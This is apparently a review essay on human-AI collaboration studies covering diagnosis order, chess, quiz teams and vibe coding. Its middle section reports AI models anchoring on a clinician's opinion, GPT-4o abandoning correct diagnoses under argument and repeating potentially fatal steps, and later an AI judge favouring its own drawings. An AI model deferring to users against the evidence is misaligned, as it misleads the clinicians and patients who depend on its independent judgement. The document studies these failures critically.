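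Doctors who go second do not always defer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which two readers judge each mammogram in turn. When the first reader made a mistake, the odds that the human second reader's final decision was correct were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Doctors may feel freer to overrule software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI was set to a threshold that produced more false alarms.

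### A randomised trial with a synthesis of both opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in a system designed to make doctors and AI respond to each other. It was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions, and it worked in three steps:

1. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. In the AI-first group the doctor saw the AI's analysis before answering, and in the human-first group the doctor answered before seeing it.
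2. The AI produced a synthesis, a table that showed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis.
3. The doctor could discuss any of this with the AI before submitting final answers.

The 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them. The doctors completed 254 AI-assisted cases, 108 by the 27 doctors in the AI-first group and 146 by the 43 in the human-first group.

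| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Human-first doctors, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI-first doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's own score is 90% in the paper's abstract but 87% in its results section. The 87% is the mean across 30 of the AI's answers, five for each case, while the 90% appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. The doctors' scores are also means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Neither group of doctors outperformed the AI alone.

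The 75% for doctors without AI comes from the human-first group's first answers, which the doctors wrote using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. The trial had no separate group that worked without AI throughout, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% could have come from taking a second look at the case, though this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant. But Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points.

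#### Better decisions when the AI went first

A separate score covered the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on these than the human-first group, with a plausible range from 1.1% to 16%. They account for only 4 of the 19 points, so the difference had a limited effect on the total. The two groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

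This result weakens the argument that answering first makes doctors think harder, because any extra thought should have improved these decisions too. But the result isn't very secure, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the statistical test treated every case as independent, even though each doctor completed about four. Doctors who do well on one case tend to do well on the next, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the published one.

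Human-first doctors also talked to the AI less. Fourteen of the 43 (33%) entered nothing beyond the required case and answers, compared with 3 of the 27 AI-first doctors (11%). All 14 still changed at least some of their answers after reading the AI's, which suggests they had not lost interest after giving their own opinion. AI-first doctors also had more reasons to type, because they could use the chat to build their answers and the synthesis was only optional for them, while the software showed it to human-first doctors automatically.

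Among the doctors who talked to the AI, those in the human-first group more often treated it like a colleague, with remarks such as "Yes, that is a great thought". Nearly all participants in both groups said they enjoyed using the system and felt more confident because of its recommendations. We can't tell from this whether they were checking its work, and Everett and colleagues did not measure how often doctors accepted the AI's mistakes. The transcripts do show at least one doctor catching a mistake. When the AI claimed that the patient had a fever, an AI-first doctor corrected it, and the AI acknowledged the error.

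#### Cases that got worse

When the doctor answered first, the AI's advice clearly improved scores on the actionable decisions on average. Scores rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), with all but one of the falls being a single point out of four.

If doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, a hospital can monitor how often they abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing it. Nobody can tell which of a doctor's mistakes came from the AI when the AI answers first, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. Asking the doctor first therefore has a practical advantage, even if it does nothing for the doctor's attention.

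### When the AI anchors on the doctor

The human-first group may have received worse advice. Its members pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that it did not always do so.

The researchers checked 58 cases, half from each group. In 48% of the human-first cases, the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. For the AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen any doctor's opinion, the researchers compared its list with what human-first doctors had written about the same patients. All three diagnoses matched in only 3% of these cases. The recommended next steps overlapped fully in 52% of the human-first cases and 24% of the AI-first ones.

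The check was small, covered only two of the six patients, and was not part of the original plan. Even so, the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, and it undermines the main reason for having the doctor go first, which is to let the doctor compare two separate opinions. If the AI's answer already reflects the doctor's opinion, their agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, but the doctor will probably find it reassuring.

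Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect on a larger scale. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight AI models, first without and then with a doctor's opinion. In some runs, the opinion was an expert's and included the correct diagnosis. In others, it was what an inexperienced doctor might write, and it omitted the correct diagnosis and included some harmful next steps. They instructed the models to do their own analysis regardless of the opinion.

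When given the expert's opinion, models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When given the misleading opinion, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's, with reasoning set to high, did not fall. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for the same Gemini model.

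Lopez and colleagues then argued with the models. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis and a doctor argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it had chosen the right diagnosis and a doctor argued plausibly for a wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. If we score GPT-4o as we would a person, its discrimination was 0.03. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched after only about 27% of correct arguments and 6% or 7% of incorrect ones, so they were harder to mislead but also harder to correct. All of these models are now at least a generation old, and the doctors' arguments were scripted, so the exact rates matter less than the large differences between models.

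One remedy is for the doctor to admit doubt. When a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" was added to the doctor's opinion, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the diagnoses they had missed because of misleading input, and they still benefited from expert input. The statement less reliably stopped models from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's independent list of diagnoses before entering the doctor's reasoning. The doctor can still answer first if the software sends the AI only the patient's details and reveals both answers afterwards. Neither could then anchor on the other. Everett and colleagues tried to get the same result by telling the AI to ignore what the doctor had written, which seems a much weaker safeguard than withholding it. Their trial cannot separate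 the effect of order on the doctors from its effect on the AI.

### How doctors who answer first handle disagreement

Answering first helps only if the doctor then makes good use of a conflicting opinion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this step with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

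The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They were far from deferring passively. They adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. That difference of 29 percentage points is about twice what Berger and colleagues found for similar disagreements.

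The sources strongly influenced whether physicians followed the AI's advice. Physicians adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. But they were also much easier to mislead when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the wrong one.

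Answering first therefore did little to protect physicians from a wrong AI answer that appeared to have evidence behind it. The numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings of the sources may partly reflect how convincing they already found the AI. Since all the physicians answered before the AI, the experiment also can't show whether they would have been misled more often if the AI had gone first.

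### Reminders of responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tried to improve what happens when a physician and an AI disagree. They randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of 96, with 24 in each group. For each of ten written cases, the physicians gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physicians moved on to the next case. If not, they could revise their answer and rate their confidence again.

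The groups differed in what the software told them about who was responsible for the result. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third, the "dynamic" group, saw reminders about responsibility only when their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's. The control group saw no such messages.

Liu and Wu measured accuracy and *calibration*, which is how closely people's confidence matches their actual performance. They converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, scored a correct diagnosis as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and took the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy:

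*calibration gap = |confidence − accuracy|*

A lower number is better. Someone certain of a wrong diagnosis has a gap of 1 on that case, and someone certain of a right one has a gap of 0.

| | Final accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Physicians who received reminders at points of disagreement were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, which suggests that pressure alone does little. Equal responsibility significantly worsened calibration and may also have lowered accuracy, though the drop in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. Liu and Wu think physicians may have relaxed because they felt someone else shared the burden,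 but the study did not measure how responsible they felt.

The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the other two groups, at rates that did not differ significantly from each other. Yet their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. The dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing which answers to revise. However, the trial did not separate responses to correct and incorrect AI advice, so it did not directly measure how well participants told the two apart.

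The calibration gap of 0.040 probably compares each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. A gap that small on individual cases would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and almost certain that they were wrong whenever they were wrong, which is hardly believable. Good calibration on average does not mean that a physician can spot errors. A physician who reports 70% confidence in every case and gets seven out of ten right is perfectly calibrated on this measure, but their confidence doesn't indicate which three are wrong.

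The trial has other limits. Its participants knew what they had been told about responsibility, and they faced no real patients or lawsuits. The groups received different statements as well as reminders at different times, so timing may not fully explain the result. Liu and Wu published their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They also warn that physicians may start to ignore the reminders over time, which a session of ten cases could not show. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the gain was large for such a short message.

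### AI that hands the case back

In the examples so far, the AI always gives an answer. In *selective prediction*, it withholds answers that are likely to be wrong and asks the doctor to decide. This is a form of trading control in which the AI decides when the doctor takes over. If it works, doctors get the AI's good advice without its worst mistakes, and regularly have to decide for themselves.

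Developers usually use simulation to test AI systems that can decline to answer. They take decisions doctors made without AI and assume doctors would make the same ones after the AI declined. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

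The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI always gave 125 of the clinicians a score for all three causes. For the other 134, it withheld the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

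The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was one of those selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | AI hands the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Handing decisions back to clinicians restored some of the accuracy lost to the misleading scores. Clinicians stopped giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% without AI. For this condition, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld some of its scores.

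People seem not to have treated the AI's silence as neutral. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken it to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other causes. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and leaves the decision on pneumonia to the clinician, the clinician may treat the heart failure and not think much further about the lungs.

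Real systems would probably be worse at choosing when to hand a decision back to the doctor. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to make the AI withhold every incorrect score, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. A hospital's AI would have to estimate its own chance of error, so it would show some incorrect scores and withhold more of the correct ones.

Clinicians who had used decision-support software in their work were 61% accurate both without AI and when the AI left the decision to them, while the accuracy of those without such experience fell from 64% to 55%. The experienced clinicians may have learned what a withheld score means. But they were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test these differences properly.

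## Choosing who leads at each move in chess and quiz games

In the medical experiments, the researchers or the software decided who answered first. In some games, the person repeatedly decides which part of the work to do and which to leave to the AI. Researchers can see what people chose and whether they chose well, because a chess engine can score every move and quiz questions have known answers. In the two studies with human players described here, people often misjudged when to lead and when to rely on the AI, but they did not simply drift into the more passive role.

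### One turn in each role

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners play each side. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as "knight", and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. The brain may not hint at the move it has in mind, according to *Hand And Brain*, a guide on Chess.com.

Suppose a person is the brain, with an AI as the hand, and wants to open by moving a knight towards the centre. They can only say "knight", which leaves the AI four legal moves, because each of the two knights can jump to two squares. The person therefore has to choose a type of piece and also guess how the AI will move it. If they expect the AI to put the knight on the edge of the board, where it does little, they may do better to name a pawn.

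When the AI names the queen late in a game, it narrows the options, but the person, as the hand, can still decide the result. In an example from the guide, two of the possible queen moves win by checkmate, while another produces a draw because it leaves the opponent with no legal move.

Neither role is passive. The brain has more say over the plan, and the hand has the final say over the move.

### Players who could switch at every move

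In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 21 members of a chess club play this variant with an AI and choose their role before every move. The players' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, ranged from 400 (a novice) to 2200 (an advanced club player). Their partner was Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves, including mistakes, and set at 1500, about the level of an intermediate club player. The players knew their partner was an AI but not how strong it was. After practising on four positions, each person played one full game against a bot near their own rating.

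Over 1,167 moves, players chose the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They changed roles on 405 moves, or about one in three. They kept using a choice they could have ignored, but the near-even split doesn't prove they were engaged, since both roles require some work.

In interviews, players said they tended to take the hand role when they faced too many options or were short of time, because the AI's choice of piece left them fewer moves to consider. They took the brain role to protect a valuable piece or prevent a blunder. One player, who had lost a knight to an early AI move, wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another took the hand role on an easy turn to test whether the AI would notice a threatened piece. The pattern fits *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people delegated more when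 they believed the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in themselves.

Players were lukewarm about their AI partner, with average ratings of 3.0 for trust, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for team cohesion on scales from 0 to 6. Two suspected that the AI sometimes played badly on purpose. Players' doubts about the AI gave them a reason to stay involved, but people may want to be involved anyway. In a different team game, *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that people preferred AI partners that let them contribute meaningfully, and that the AI's performance did not significantly influence their preferences.

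#### Before and after a switch

For the detailed analysis, Nargund and colleagues left out first moves and positions that one side had already clearly won, leaving 992 choices, 341 of them switches. Webcam tracking showed that players' gaze was more scattered before a switch, with a vertical spread of 633 pixels compared with 563 when they kept their role. This suggests that they looked more widely over the board as they reconsidered, though the difference was small compared with the variation from move to move. Switches were not significantly more common in positions that the researchers' formula rated as critical, so players may have been responding to how hard a position felt.

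Moves were worse after players switched roles. They lost an average of 0.79 pawns by a chess engine's estimate, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. After allowing for differences between players, the expected loss was 29% higher after a switch.

Switching may use up attention. One player described the brain role as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and predicting what the AI would do with it. But players may also have switched when they were already confused and likely to make mistakes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because players chose when to switch. Move quality also didn't depend only on the person, since the AI made the final choice whenever the person was the brain.

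#### Predicting a switch

A system that could tell when someone wanted to change roles might offer to swap at the right moment. The researchers trained a program to predict switches from players' gaze, their timing, the board and the history of the game. They scored it partly by *precision*, the share of predicted switches that really happened, and *recall*, the share of real switches that it predicted. The F1 score combines the two:

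*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The program had a precision of 50% and a recall of 56%, which gives an F1 of 0.53.

That is a weak result because switches made up 39% of the test samples, so a program that predicted a switch every time would have a precision of 39%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.56. The trained program did better on balanced accuracy, scoring 60% compared with 50% for guessing. This measure averages the shares of switches and non-switches identified correctly. But most of the program's success came from information about the board. With gaze and timing alone, it was barely better than chance, so a system that relied on them would often offer to swap at the wrong time.

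#### What 21 players can show

The study includes nearly a thousand choices, enough to reveal patterns that many players share, such as worse moves after a switch. But it had only 21 players, too few to show reliably how novices and experts differ, especially as the AI was stronger than some of them and weaker than others. Each person played only one game, so the study can't show whether people would settle into a single role with more practice. No group had a fixed role, so it also can't show whether having a choice kept people more engaged or improved their play.

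### Whether a stronger engine would be a better partner

Several players complained about Maia's mistakes, but an earlier study, *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a stronger engine may not be a better partner. It tested whether an engine could be *skill-compatible*, meaning that it plays well but leaves positions that a weaker partner can handle. The partners were simulated. In the main tests, a version of Maia imitated players rated 1100, who are around the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

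The engines played in two formats. In hand-and-brain, the strong engine was the brain. In "tag team", a coin flip before each move decided which partner would make it, and the partners could not consult each other. A strong engine in a tag team therefore has to avoid positions that its partner cannot play well.

The strongest engine was Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Hamade and colleagues built three other engines that accounted for a weak partner, and tested each against a team of Leela and the same kind of partner. In the tag-team format, the best of the three won 66.5% of the points by simulating the next two moves, including the possibility that a weak player would make them. In hand-and-brain, the best was a version of Maia that searched ahead using its own predictions of human-like play, and it won about 60%.

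These two engines took only 14% and 0.5% of the points against Leela in ordinary one-against-one chess, so the strongest engine was not the best partner. Similarly, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often picks a worse move that suits his partner better.

Some of the gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, not from helping the partner. In hand-and-brain, the most successful new engine made its partner's moves slightly worse on average, but made up for this by drawing more mistakes from its opponents. Engines built for Maia lost their advantage when paired with a weak partner that played in a very different style. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work.

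### Why it is hard to choose whose move to play

A series of "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 was open to people, programs, and "centaurs", teams in which a human and a program analysed positions together and the human made the final decisions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although programs were already stronger than people. Centaur players said it was important to know where the program was better than they were and where it was worse. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cautions against treating this history as a simple success, because an engine may improve a human's play without the pair being better than the engine alone.

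Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulation to study how hard it is to choose between two partners. Maia stood in for the human and teamed up with a version of Leela of similar strength. When they disagreed, a "manager" program decided whose move to play. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
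| Team managed by a program trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by a program that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

At its deepest setting, the strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but as manager it could raise the team's score only to 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, rather than Maia and Leela. The manager trained on the team's results did better without seeing the moves the partners proposed, so information about the partners' strengths seems to have helped more than information about the best move.

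The manager that scored 0.80 had advance information about how the opponent would respond, so no real player could match it, but its score shows how much a team could gain from better choices. It rarely picked the weaker partner, which suggests that a few decisions account for much of the gain and are difficult to recognise.

When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither the chess engine nor the trained manager could make the team better than Leela alone. Similarly, people working with today's AI systems may not be able to tell when their own judgement would improve the result, even if it sometimes would.

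### Deciding when an AI teammate may answer

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied delegation and adoption in the same people. They ran 24 quiz matches with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams of up to three. Each team picked two AIs for each match, at first knowing only their nicknames.

"Tossup" questions tested delegation. A host read clues aloud, from hard to easy, and any human or AI could buzz in and answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost five, and the rest of the team could no longer answer. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, but had to decide without knowing what the AI would answer next. In one game, an AI buzzed in early with "Willy Wonka" and 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

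The study's count of 387 delegation decisions is the number of recorded responses to tossups, whereas teams actively muted an AI about 150 times. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round, so people were quite willing to take the AI's turn away. They had reason to, since 29.4% of the AIs' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and these teams got 79% of the largest possible gain. Yet only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Most (73%) came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions. This standard was harsh, because finding the best moment required knowing every later question and answer. A mute also lasted the whole game, which made an early mistake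 more harmful, so Gor and colleagues recommend finer controls, such as muting an AI on particular topics.

### Deference and stubbornness in the quiz

A team that answered a tossup correctly earned a three-part "bonus" question, which tested adoption. For each part, the people first agreed on their own answer, then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. This human-first workflow produced 1,440 decisions.

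The people were right 42.8% of the time on their own, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AIs would have given 77.6%, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. This is better than most human-AI combinations achieve, partly because the question writers tried to write questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones, so people would probably add less today.

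Gor and colleagues report in the published version that teams under-relied on the AI in 3.7% of cases and over-relied on it in 1.5%. Under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. These percentages are based on very different numbers of cases. A preprint reports slightly different rates but includes the number of cases behind them, so readers can calculate the number of errors.

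| What the team did | Errors | Cases | Preprint rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer and missed a correct AI answer | 39 | 998 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one | 11 | 666 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Kept a wrong answer that one AI shared when the other AI was right | 20 | 31 | 64.5% | 60.7% |

The two overall rates make teams look better than they were. By the paper's definition, the 998 cases should include only those where the team was wrong and an AI had the right answer. That number looks too high, and adding the 666 gives more than the study's 1,440 decisions. The 998 probably include cases where neither AI could have helped. The preprint also reports that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which suggests they missed closer to 5.6% of their real opportunities.

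Similarly, at least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases in which the team was right, so there was little pressure to change. In the other 62, neither AI agreed, and teams gave up their right answer eight times (12.9%). This fairly low rate is a better measure of deference than 1.7%. The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested gave up 35.4% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they worked alone, while the quiz players could confer.

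Teams were stubborn mostly when they were confident. They missed the AI's correct answer 16.9% of the time when confident in a wrong one, compared with 1.1% when unsure. About half of the misses came from the 31 cases in which one AI shared the team's mistake. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may have been partly reasonable, because the team and one AI outnumbered the other AI, and the AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for deciding which of them to believe.

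When teams had no answer or doubted their own, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases, and that answer was right in 73.4% of these. A team with no idea of the answer loses nothing by taking the AI's, and it often had to choose between two AIs that disagreed, so the high adoption rate does not necessarily mean that teams deferred passively. When choosing between AIs, people tended to favour explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but neither was a good sign that the answer was correct. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign.

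When the AIs disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one, going from 27.1% of cases to 75.0% over the tournament. Practice may not explain all of this improvement, because the question themes changed between rounds and teams could pick different AIs. Each session also lasted only about two hours, too short to show the gradual move towards automatic approval that researchers have seen among users of coding agents.

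## Humans and AI giving instructions in the same coding chain

The chess and quiz players chose when to lead. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) assigned the turns instead, so they could compare chains of work in which people took all, most, some or none of them. *Vibe coding* means producing software by telling a model what to do in ordinary language instead of writing the code. The study included 20 experiments and 737 people, and is the most direct test so far of mixing human and AI turns.

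### How a chain works

The aim of each chain was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, as an SVG, a drawing that consists of code for shapes, positions and colours. There were two jobs. The *instructor* said in words what the drawing needed, and the *selector* decided which version to keep. A chain ran for 15 rounds:

1. In the first round, the instructor describes the target picture, and GPT-5 turns the description into code.
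2. In the second round, an instructor compares the drawing with the target and says what to change. GPT-5 edits the code accordingly.
3. From the third round on, a selector first looks at the target and two versions of the drawing and keeps the closer one. The instructor then compares that version with the target and writes the next instruction.

GPT-5 wrote the code in every chain. In that role it never saw the target, so it depended entirely on the instructions.

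In most experiments, one participant did both jobs for a round, then another took over. In one experiment, ten people each worked alone on three chains for all 15 rounds, which is closer to an ordinary session with a coding agent. Afterwards, 120 other people gave 21,000 ratings of how closely the drawings resembled their targets.

### Chains led by people and chains led by AI

When people did both jobs, the drawings improved over the rounds. When GPT-5 did both, the drawings started out about as good but got worse. By the last three rounds, the human-led chains were rated 1.01 points higher than the AI-led chains, at about 2.70 versus 1.69, going by the published differences between experiments.

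Neither result was good. Hu and colleagues gave AI raters a seven-point scale on which 2 means "mostly dissimilar" and 3 means "slightly similar". People were clearly better at directing GPT-5, but they were still far from the target after 15 rounds.

People mostly wrote short instructions about what to change next, while GPT-5 wrote long, detailed descriptions. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not remove the gap, so length alone was not the problem. Hu and colleagues think the AI aimed for a complete description when the task needed a useful next step.

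People saw the drawing itself while the AI instructor and selector saw only its code, so the comparison was not quite even. Hu and colleagues therefore tried two other versions. The AI finished 0.59 points behind the human-led chains when it saw only the rendered drawing, and 1.25 points behind when it saw both the drawing and the code. The team regards both results as similar to the main one, and the drawings did not improve over the rounds in either version. But 0.59 is well below the main result's gap of 1.01, so part of the AI's disadvantage may have come from having to infer from code what a drawing looked like.

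### Fixed shares of human turns

In three further experiments, people took about 75%, 50% or 25% of the turns and GPT-5 took the rest, in random order. Whoever had the turn did both jobs. None of these mixed chains improved over the rounds.

| Share of turns taken by people | Rating in the last rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 |
| 75% | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.02 |
| 25% | 1.85 |
| 0% | 1.69 |

More human turns led to better drawings, but the benefit was not proportional. Chains with 75% human turns and 25% GPT-5 turns scored 2.23, only about half of the way from the score of AI-led chains to that of fully human-led ones. If each human turn had added the same amount, they would have scored about 2.45.

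Hu and colleagues suggest that even a little AI guidance can take a drawing in a direction that people cannot fully correct in later turns. This is plausible, since each instructor starts from the result of the previous turns. If one instruction results in a giraffe with a second neck, the next person has to use their turn to remove it.

The comparison with the fully human-led chains has some weaknesses. People in the mixed chains took one turn each, while those in the main experiment took ten, although the team found that people did not get better or worse over repeated turns. People in the mixed chains were also older, with an average age of 48 to 54 compared with 42. These differences probably don't explain why none of the three mixes improved, but they make the exact size of the loss uncertain.

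### Splitting the two jobs

Hu and colleagues then gave one job to people and the other to GPT-5 for a whole chain.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating in the last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | AI | 2.88 |
| Human | Human | 2.70 |
| AI | Human | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | 1.69 |

Replacing the human selector with an AI made no significant difference when a human wrote the instructions. When an AI wrote them, a human selector raised the rating by about 0.59 points, more than half of the gap between AI-led and human-led chains. The team also tested chains with no selector, in which every revision went forward. They concluded from all these results that writing the instructions was the critical human contribution and that people could often leave selection to AI.

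These results are the best evidence that who gives the instructions matters more than how many turns people take. When a human gave every instruction and an AI made every selection, people made half of the decisions and the drawings scored 2.88. In the 75% mix, people made about three quarters of the decisions and the drawings scored 2.23. The main difference is that GPT-5 gave none of the instructions in the first arrangement and about a quarter of them in the second.

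It is less clear that the AI was a good selector. Human instructors may not need a good selector, either because most of their revisions are improvements or because they can repair a bad choice in the next round. When GPT-5 rated finished drawings, it was less sensitive than people to the difference between human-led and AI-led work, and it tended to favour the drawings it had directed.

There are also signs of a technical fault. In one experiment, the AI selector had to explain its choices and suggest improvements, and these chains still finished 0.88 points behind the human-led ones. But in two published examples of its feedback, the AI wrote that neither drawing had displayed and it had picked the first one as a placeholder. The AI selector in the main experiment could answer only with a number, so nobody would have noticed a similar fault there.

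### What the chains show about engagement

Hu and colleagues measured the quality of drawings, not attention. In the mixed chains each person took a single turn, so no participant alternated with an AI for long enough to become bored or complacent. The study can therefore show whether a human turn affects the result, but not whether regular turns keep a person alert.

The selectors' choices provide some evidence about deference. People kept the newest version 66% of the time when a person had written the instructions, but 34% of the time when GPT-5 had. Someone who approved every revision without looking would have kept both kinds equally often. Hu and colleagues did not report how often people kept revisions that were actually better or how often they kept worse ones, so we can't calculate discrimination.

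Checking was also unusually easy, because anyone can see which of two drawings looks more like a cat, whereas a programmer has to find a mistake in code they may not have read. In 41% of the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project.

### A task in which mixed turns worked better

Several of the same researchers found nearly the opposite in a word-guessing game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked groups to find a hidden word in ten rounds of ten guesses. After each guess, the player saw a score for how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word. Only the best guess so far went on to the next player. In the mixed groups, a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round, and people played about half the rounds.

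The mixed groups beat both the human-only and the AI-only groups. Their advantage over the human-only groups was mainly speed, since those groups had caught up by the last two rounds. The mixed groups' average best score was 87.8, compared with 65.3 for the AI-only groups. People tried words from many areas, while the AI on its own nearly always stayed close to the best guess it had received, even when that guess was poor. People played about as well in mixed groups as in human-only ones, but the AI did considerably better when it could build on people's guesses.

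The two studies probably had different results because a bad turn could do more damage in the coding chain. In the word game, an exact score protected the group's progress, so a bad round only wasted time. In the coding chain, a bad instruction changed the drawing itself, and the only protection was a selector's impression of which version looked better. Random turns therefore seem much safer when bad ones can be reliably discarded. Most programming falls between these two cases, because automated tests can reject code that fails but can't reject an unwanted design.

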